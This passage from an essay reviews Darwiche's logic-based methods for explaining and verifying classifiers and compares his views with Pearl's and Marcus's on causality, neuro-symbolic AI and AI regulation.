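Darwiche has presented this work in many talks, using examples that people can follow without knowing logic. USC CAIS, a centre at the University of Southern California that studies AI in society, announced one for 7 November 2018 (USC CAIS, 2018). According to the centre's report on the talk, he described a classifier that predicted from a student's exam answers whether the student would pass. If Susan correctly answers every question that Jack does, she should pass whenever he passes. This property is called monotonicity. His group's method can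 check it for all possible students at once, and it showed that the classifier did not always satisfy it.

A cancer classifier had a more alarming fault. Given two patients who differed only in that one had a relevant personal history, it classified that patient's tumour as benign and the other's as malignant. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such faults because the test data may not contain such pairs. Darwiche connected this work with his distinction between models and functions. Compilation recovers some of what a model would have offered, since it lets people compare what the function has learned with what they know.

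Darwiche introduced a new theme, finding bias through unbiased decisions, in *Symbolic Reasoning About Machine Learning Systems* (Darwiche, 2020), an invited talk that January. For a talk at Oregon State University, he promised to show which minimal aspects of an input guarantee a decision and which must change to reverse it. At Imperial College London, he covered all three roles of logic. He has been careful about the method's scope. The abstract of *Explaining the Decisions of AI Systems* (Darwiche, 2022), an online talk hosted by Rutgers University, lists decision trees, random forests, Bayesian networks and "some limited types of neural networks".

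### What the guarantee covers

Many popular explanation tools treat the classifier as a black box and estimate which features matter by testing different inputs. Anchors, for example, looks for a set of features that makes the same decision highly likely. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) reported that the feature sets these tools produce are usually not sufficient for the decision, so the decision can change even when every feature in the set stays fixed.

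He made a similar objection to Shapley values, a widely used method that scores each feature by its average contribution. One of his examples has four yes-or-no features. The third appears in no sufficient reason for the decision, yet its score is 0.083. The fourth appears in a sufficient reason with the second, but its score is zero. Anyone who used the scores to decide which feature to ignore would therefore ignore the fourth instead of the third.

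These results are correct, but they measure the popular tools against a standard the tools were not designed to meet. Anchors covers likely inputs, and a Shapley value is an average. A sufficient reason also covers inputs that would never occur, such as images of random noise, so it may include features that hardly matter in practice. Darwiche describes the black-box methods as approximations that tend to scale better but offer no hard guarantees. An approximation may be enough for a loan company that wants a general overview of its classifier, but not for a court that wants to know whether an applicant's gender could have changed the outcome. Marques-Silva stressed this kind of use in a conference talk, *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), calling guaranteed rigour "paramount in high-stakes uses of AI".

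However, the guarantee applies only to the classifier. If Lara did not have diabetes, the classifier's output would be no, but only a causal model could show whether she would then be free of the disease. A perfectly accurate explanation can also explain a bad decision, as the three pixels did, and it is then valuable because it shows people that they should not trust the network. Logic can provide evidence about whether a system deserves trust, but someone must act on that evidence to make the system trustworthy.

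### How large a network can logic handle?

Compiling even a single unit of a neural network takes a lot of computing resources. Shi and colleagues compiled units with 256 inputs, rounding the weights to limit the size of the result. With two digits of precision, a unit trained to distinguish 0 from 1 kept an accuracy of 98.6 percent. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Darwiche said that larger applications mainly need better compilers, and suggested regular competitions to encourage work on them.

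Later researchers handled larger networks mostly by avoiding full compilation. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a network, to check whether some features can vary without changing the decision. Exact verification is also a hard problem. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by replacing the network with a smaller one, built so that any sufficient explanation for the small network also holds for the original. It then refines the small network step by step until the explanation is minimal.

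*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses fast approximate bounds to discard many irrelevant pixels at once. For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the best earlier method produced explanations that averaged 160 pixels and took 57 seconds each. Combining it with FAME reduced this to 114 pixels and 34 seconds. The researchers also produced what they believed were the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on small colour photographs.

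Researchers have gained scale partly by accepting a narrower guarantee for these explanations than for the three-pixel one. In the digit experiment, the pixels outside the explanation could vary by at most 0.05, whereas Shi and colleagues let them take any value. An explanation with more than a hundred pixels is also hard for a person to use.

An annual competition for verifiers had 8 teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 11 in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists test networks with as few as about 100 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and as many as 138 million. The largest is an image classifier. The benchmark for classifying sentences uses a network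 with only about 4,000 parameters, and the one for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000. The tools cannot necessarily prove everything asked about a listed network, and the organisers still call neural network verification "an open problem".

By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

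AI may help to narrow this gap. In two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to build the verifier that came second among the 13 tools in 2026. Faster tools would not remove the underlying hardness, though, and size is not the only obstacle. Darwiche's argument still applies to a language model if prompts are limited in length and the model chooses each word in a fixed way. Its input consists of discrete pieces of text, so a formula could in principle describe its behaviour exactly. But a sufficient reason for an answer would have to guarantee that answer whatever the rest of the prompt said, even if it were an instruction to answer differently. For many prompts, the reason would probably have to include almost every word.

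## Where Darwiche differs from Pearl and Marcus

Darwiche thinks that fitting functions to data leaves something out. Judea Pearl and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, have argued the same for years. But the three make claims of different strength, and the progress of AI in 2026 affects each differently.

### Pearl's limit

Pearl's argument concerns what data can settle, whatever program analyses them. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, with one yes-or-no fact about each of them besides treatment and recovery:

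| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | No drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact true | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Fact false | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All patients | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

If the column records whether the patient is under 50, the drug does nothing. Younger patients took it more often and recovered more often, and within each age group it made no difference. If the column records whether the patient had low blood pressure a week later, the drug may have lowered blood pressure and so raised recovery from 40 to 70 percent. The numbers are the same in both cases. Data from more patients would make the percentages more precise, and a larger neural network might fit them better, but neither would show which account is right. People can tell from the column's label because they already know that drugs can change blood pressure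 but not age.

Pearl (2019) wrote in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* that the effects of interventions "cannot be inferred from passive observations alone, regardless of how big the data". He rejected the claim that guarding against overfitting makes deep learning more than curve fitting, arguing that a system stays at the level of association as long as it only optimises some property of the observed data. Pearl (2018) had concluded in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* that such systems "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI". The 2019 article is more careful, and exempts prediction, diagnosis and recognition from the limit.

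Some researchers hope that a network with enough raw data will eventually learn causal concepts, just as evolution produced them. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, replied that evolution is too slow to copy. When COVID-19 broke out, people had to act on sparse and unreliable data, and could do so only because they already had models of how epidemics spread. He compared discovering causal structure to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is "probably impossible if you haven't seen a needle before".

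Pearl revised part of this view because of language models. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Mackenzie, his co-author on *The Book of Why*, asked for his first reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl said that he was impressed and "had to reconsider" his proof that such systems could not answer causal questions. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* expresses surprise at this concession. The proof assumed that a system learns from raw observations, whereas language models learn from text. New Savanna's *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) calls this "learning from the map, not the territory" and reports an example in which a model learns from what doctors wrote about treatments, not from the hospital's data on them, and the doctors already had a causal model in mind.

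Pearl means this as a criticism, but it also weakens his case. In *The Book of Why*, a map stood for the kind of model that lets a traveller work out a way around a closed road. A system that learns from millions of such maps may pick up much of the causal knowledge he thought it would lack. He still holds that more data and computing power will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the episode summary for *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast Making Sense.

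### Marcus's forecast

Marcus's objection is about generalization. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten weaknesses of neural networks, including their need for huge amounts of data and trouble with hierarchical structure. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes an experiment he ran in the 1990s. He trained a simple network to repeat binary numbers, but showed it only even ones. These all end in 0, so the network learned to end every answer in 0 and failed on odd numbers, whereas people see the rule "repeat the input" at once. Marcus concluded that a system needs symbols, in this case a variable that can stand for any number. He proposed combining networks with symbolic reasoning, a large store of knowledge and models of the world.

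Marcus makes his current case for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic representations or reasoning, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026). Valid logical reasoning stays valid when one name replaces another, but Belle and Marcus suggest that language models may do well on tasks from their training and fail on slight variations. They cite studies from Apple and Salesforce in which models struggled to carry out exact procedures, and infer that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". This inference goes further than the evidence, since failures of 2025 models cannot show that later ones will fail in the same way.

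### Common ground

Darwiche, Pearl and Marcus all accept that neural networks are very good at finding patterns, and want to combine them with explicit knowledge. Darwiche credited Pearl with inspiring his 2018 argument, and took from him the example of diet and heart disease and the comparison with eagles. Pearl in turn thanked Darwiche for conversations about the 2019 article, and mentioned Darwiche's term "function-fitting" as another name for the level of association.

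Pearl's levels classify the information behind an answer, while Darwiche's division concerns how a system computes it, so the two do not quite match. For example, a network trained on the results of randomised trials can predict the effect of a treatment even though it is function-based. A Bayesian network learned from hospital records is a model in Darwiche's sense, but it cannot predict that effect unless someone justifies the direction of its arrows.

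Searches turned up no public statement by Darwiche on large language models. None of the titles in the dblp bibliography's list of his publications up to 2025 is about them. One can apply his 2018 criteria to these models, but the results are not his opinions.

### Could a larger function be enough?

Pearl argues that learned functions alone cannot answer causal questions, and offers a proof. Marcus predicts that they will fail more broadly, based on their past failures. Darwiche asks which tasks have functions compact enough to store and learn, and leaves the question open. He notes that the success of functions surprised machine learning researchers as well as the rest of the field, which was a good reason not to make a firm forecast.

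Marcus's forecast has fared worst. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) found that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. New proofs require the sort of strict symbolic reasoning that Belle and Marcus called brittle.

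Familiarity with the material cannot easily explain the results on ARC-AGI-3 either. In this test, a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. Astra reached 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model also affects its score.

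Marcus's reply is that such systems are no longer purely neural. Belle and Marcus count language models with code interpreters as neuro-symbolic, along with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a language model guides a search for proofs and the proof checker Lean verifies them. On this view, the October proofs with Lean code support him. But if any model that can run a program is neuro-symbolic, the claim that AI needs neuro-symbolic methods predicts little, because it is compatible with almost everything the large laboratories now do. The published code also doesn't show whether the model needed a checker to find its proofs or only to certify them.

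Browning and LeCun defended learned systems in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. They recalled that critics had repeatedly declared neural networks stuck, first on non-linear functions in the 1960s, later on the difficulty of training, and after 2012 on the need for labelled data. Each time, researchers got past the obstacle. Browning and LeCun agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must manipulate symbols, but thought that a network could learn to do so, as children learn arithmetic. In their view, a built-in symbolic module would only force all reasoning through a bottleneck.

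Browning and LeCun regarded symbols as inventions that people use in the world, like words and maps, more than as machinery inside the head. A network that writes Lean code and submits it to a checker fits this view well, because it uses logic much as a mathematician uses a proof assistant. But people wrote the checker's rules by hand, and those rules are why people trust the result. Browning and LeCun also conceded that nobody can build human-like intelligence "just by scaling up", so their disagreement with Marcus was about whether symbol use must be built in.

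None of this contradicts Pearl's limit. A theorem follows from its axioms, and no hidden cause can distort it. In ARC-AGI-3, the system acts and sees what happens, so it collects the interventional data that Pearl says observers lack. A preprint from Sonali Parbhoo's team at Imperial College London makes the same distinction. As Yanjiang (2026) summarises it in *Why LLMs Can't See Cause*, language models cannot infer causation from passive data, but agents that choose their own experiments can discover causal structure. The important difference is therefore whether a system only observes or also acts, and a language model that can run experiments can do both.

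Tests of causal reasoning in language models are harder to interpret. Benchmark results increasingly show human-like answers about interventions and counterfactuals, but many benchmarks use subjects that the training text covers heavily. The output "aspirin relieves headaches" may just repeat what people have written. A more informative test would describe invented mechanisms, like those of the imaginary drug that would have saved one in 46 of the untreated patients who died, and ask for the consequences. Pearl's theorem does not rule out success on such a test, because the question supplies the causal model.

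The meaning of the 2026 results for Darwiche's question depends on whether a model that writes out its steps, or calls a proof checker, is still function-based. It arguably is, because its developers fit its weights to data and each word comes from another evaluation of the same function. Darwiche argued similarly when deep learning researchers told him that their networks learn representations. He called designing a network's structure "function engineering", because the designers keep whatever structure makes the outputs match the data. If such a model is function-based, functions can handle a far wider class of tasks than the perception problems of 2018.

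The case against rests on Darwiche's definition, in which getting an answer from a function takes no reasoning. A model that writes thousands of steps, abandons a failed approach and tries another is doing more than one quick evaluation. If it also calls a proof checker, it resembles AlphaGo, which Darwiche gives as an example of integration.

Integration better describes a model with a proof checker. A model that only writes out its steps is a mixed case, because a fitted function produces each step but getting from question to answer takes a long computation. Such models succeed, which shows that the function from a partial argument to a sensible next step is compact enough to learn. Darwiche's question about Go was whether a compact function leads straight from a hard problem to its solution, and the success of these models does not show that one does.

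### What has to be added?

Pearl would add a causal model. His scheme takes a causal graph, a question and data, and first derives a formula for the answer or reports that none exists. When the graph shows age affecting both treatment and recovery, the formula averages the recovery rates of the two age groups, which gives 55 percent with or without the drug. The scheme then estimates the formula's value from the data. Pearl writes that deep learning excels at this kind of estimation, so the network has a useful but subordinate role in his scheme.

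Marcus would also add symbols and prior structure, but he is less particular about their form. Belle and Marcus welcome networks that pass their outputs to logic programs, training methods that penalise broken rules, and language models that translate a puzzle into logic for a solver. They concede that combining networks with symbols does not by itself address causality. For example, the rule "whenever the alarm sounds, there is smoke" is symbolic, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect smoke after pressing the alarm's test button.

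Darwiche emphasizes logic as a means of computation. In his abstract for VCLA's *World Logic Day Lecture* (2024), he says that logic has served AI mostly as a "calculus of events", and less as the calculus of truth and falsehood that people usually take it for. An event here is a set of situations, such as all the images that a network labels 0, and the task is to count the situations or add up their probabilities.

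This concern also led him to criticise his own side. He recalled in 2018 that when probabilistic methods solved problems of commonsense reasoning in the late 1980s, departments famous for symbolic logic almost stopped teaching it, even though probabilities are assigned to logical propositions. Pearl had led the move to probability, so Darwiche's complaint about researchers "bullied by success" applies to the success of probabilistic methods as well as to that of deep learning.

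The three proposals overlap in places. Pearl also recommends compiling knowledge, so that what is discovered once can be used to answer many questions. One branch of neuro-symbolic AI that Belle and Marcus describe grew out of weighted model counting, a technique Darwiche helped develop that adds up the weights of all situations that satisfy a formula. But a system can have what one proposal adds and still lack what the others add. A chatbot with a calculator has symbols but no causal model, and a correct causal model with thousands of variables may be too slow to answer any question.

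### Rival or subject matter?

Marcus presents symbolic reasoning as a part that learned systems lack, so his argument weakens whenever they succeed without it. Darwiche also uses symbolic reasoning to analyze trained networks. That analysis is still needed as networks improve, and may become more important as people rely on them more, but the exact methods work only on small networks. Pearl is closer to Darwiche than to Marcus here. He wants machine learning researchers to understand how people interpret and misinterpret the functions their algorithms find, since users will always ask for causal explanations.

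Guy Van den Broeck, another UCLA professor, proposes a further possibility, in which a symbolic algorithm works inside a language model while the model writes. He has published with Darwiche on circuits, and Darwiche, who nearly gave up on the 2018 essay, thanked him for keeping it alive, but the argument about language models is Van den Broeck's own. *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2025) begins with a trade-off. Deductive algorithms are always correct but have a narrow scope and may take impossibly long, while language models have an unlimited scope and answer quickly but are only often correct.

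Suppose a model has written "It's a pain" and must continue without becoming offensive. By Bayes' rule, one should multiply the model's own probability for each next word by the probability that the text will stay inoffensive after that word:

| Next word | Language model's probability | Probability of staying inoffensive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| to | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

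The model gives "in" the higher probability, but "to" has the larger product. The third column is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible continuation, and there are more possible 20-word continuations than atoms in the universe. Van den Broeck's group therefore trains a tractable circuit to approximate the language model and computes the sum on the circuit. For a constraint such as "use these three words in this order", the time needed grows in proportion to the length of the text and the size of the constraint.

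Any word that would make such a constraint impossible to satisfy gets probability zero, so the finished text is certain to meet it. GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to use "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order, put "dog" before "caught". The group's system, Ctrl-G, produced "A pair of frisbee players are caught in a dog fight." Van den Broeck reports that Ctrl-G with a small open model clearly beat GPT-4, which was more than 100 times larger, in a text-editing test with required phrases and lengths.

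Those comparisons involve models that are now old. Newer ones may follow such instructions without help, but they still would not guarantee it. The method's guarantee covers only what a formal rule can express, such as which words appear and how long the text is. The method relies on a learned classifier to judge whether a text is offensive, so there it gives only an estimate. The group also got a model to solve a school arithmetic problem correctly by requiring it to use every number in the question, but this helps only if someone knows that every number matters.

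The circuit in Ctrl-G has two billion learned parameters and computes its answer in a forward pass, like a neural network. Van den Broeck joked that his audience had hoped for reasoning algorithms and got "another lousy feedforward neural network". But he has a theorem that, for the sums his method needs, a reasonably small circuit exists whenever any fast algorithm does. So some reasoning can become a function that is quick to evaluate, which is the idea behind Darwiche's compilation. In the abstract of *Symbolic Reasoning about Large Language Models* (2025), Van den Broeck described the aim as building reasoning algorithms into the architecture of language models. He made the case again to software researchers in April 2026, in an invited talk listed on ETAPS's *Guy Van den Broeck* page.

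### Danger and regulation

In 2018, Darwiche offered reassurance about doomsday scenarios based on his view that AI had succeeded on easier versions of old problems. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 does not fit that description, so his view no longer supports the reassurance. This does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and his case for regulating limited systems never depended on how capable AI would become.

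Pearl discussed existential risk with the podcaster Sam Harris in January 2026. Summify's outline of the conversation includes the risks that an AGI might improve itself and pursue its own goals, which it describes as serious but not imminent from current language models. It also mentions an arms race that rewards recklessness. The outline presents these points as themes of the conversation and does not attribute them to Pearl alone. If machines need causal models to reach human-level intelligence, as Pearl argues, the research he recommends would also bring any dangers of that intelligence closer.

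Marcus has been the most active of the three in politics. In May 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should go through safety reviews, like those for drugs, before companies release them widely. His idea is close to the Horvitz proposal that Darwiche had mentioned. Marcus's doubts about language models strengthen his case for regulation, since an unreliable system that people trust can do harm even if it is not especially intelligent.

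Marcus does not expect better technology to remove the need for rules. He and Belle write that neuro-symbolic AI is no "magic solution for trustworthiness", because formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. His opponents Browning and LeCun agree on this point, and answered "no" to the question of whether hybrid systems would help with the ethical problems of AI.
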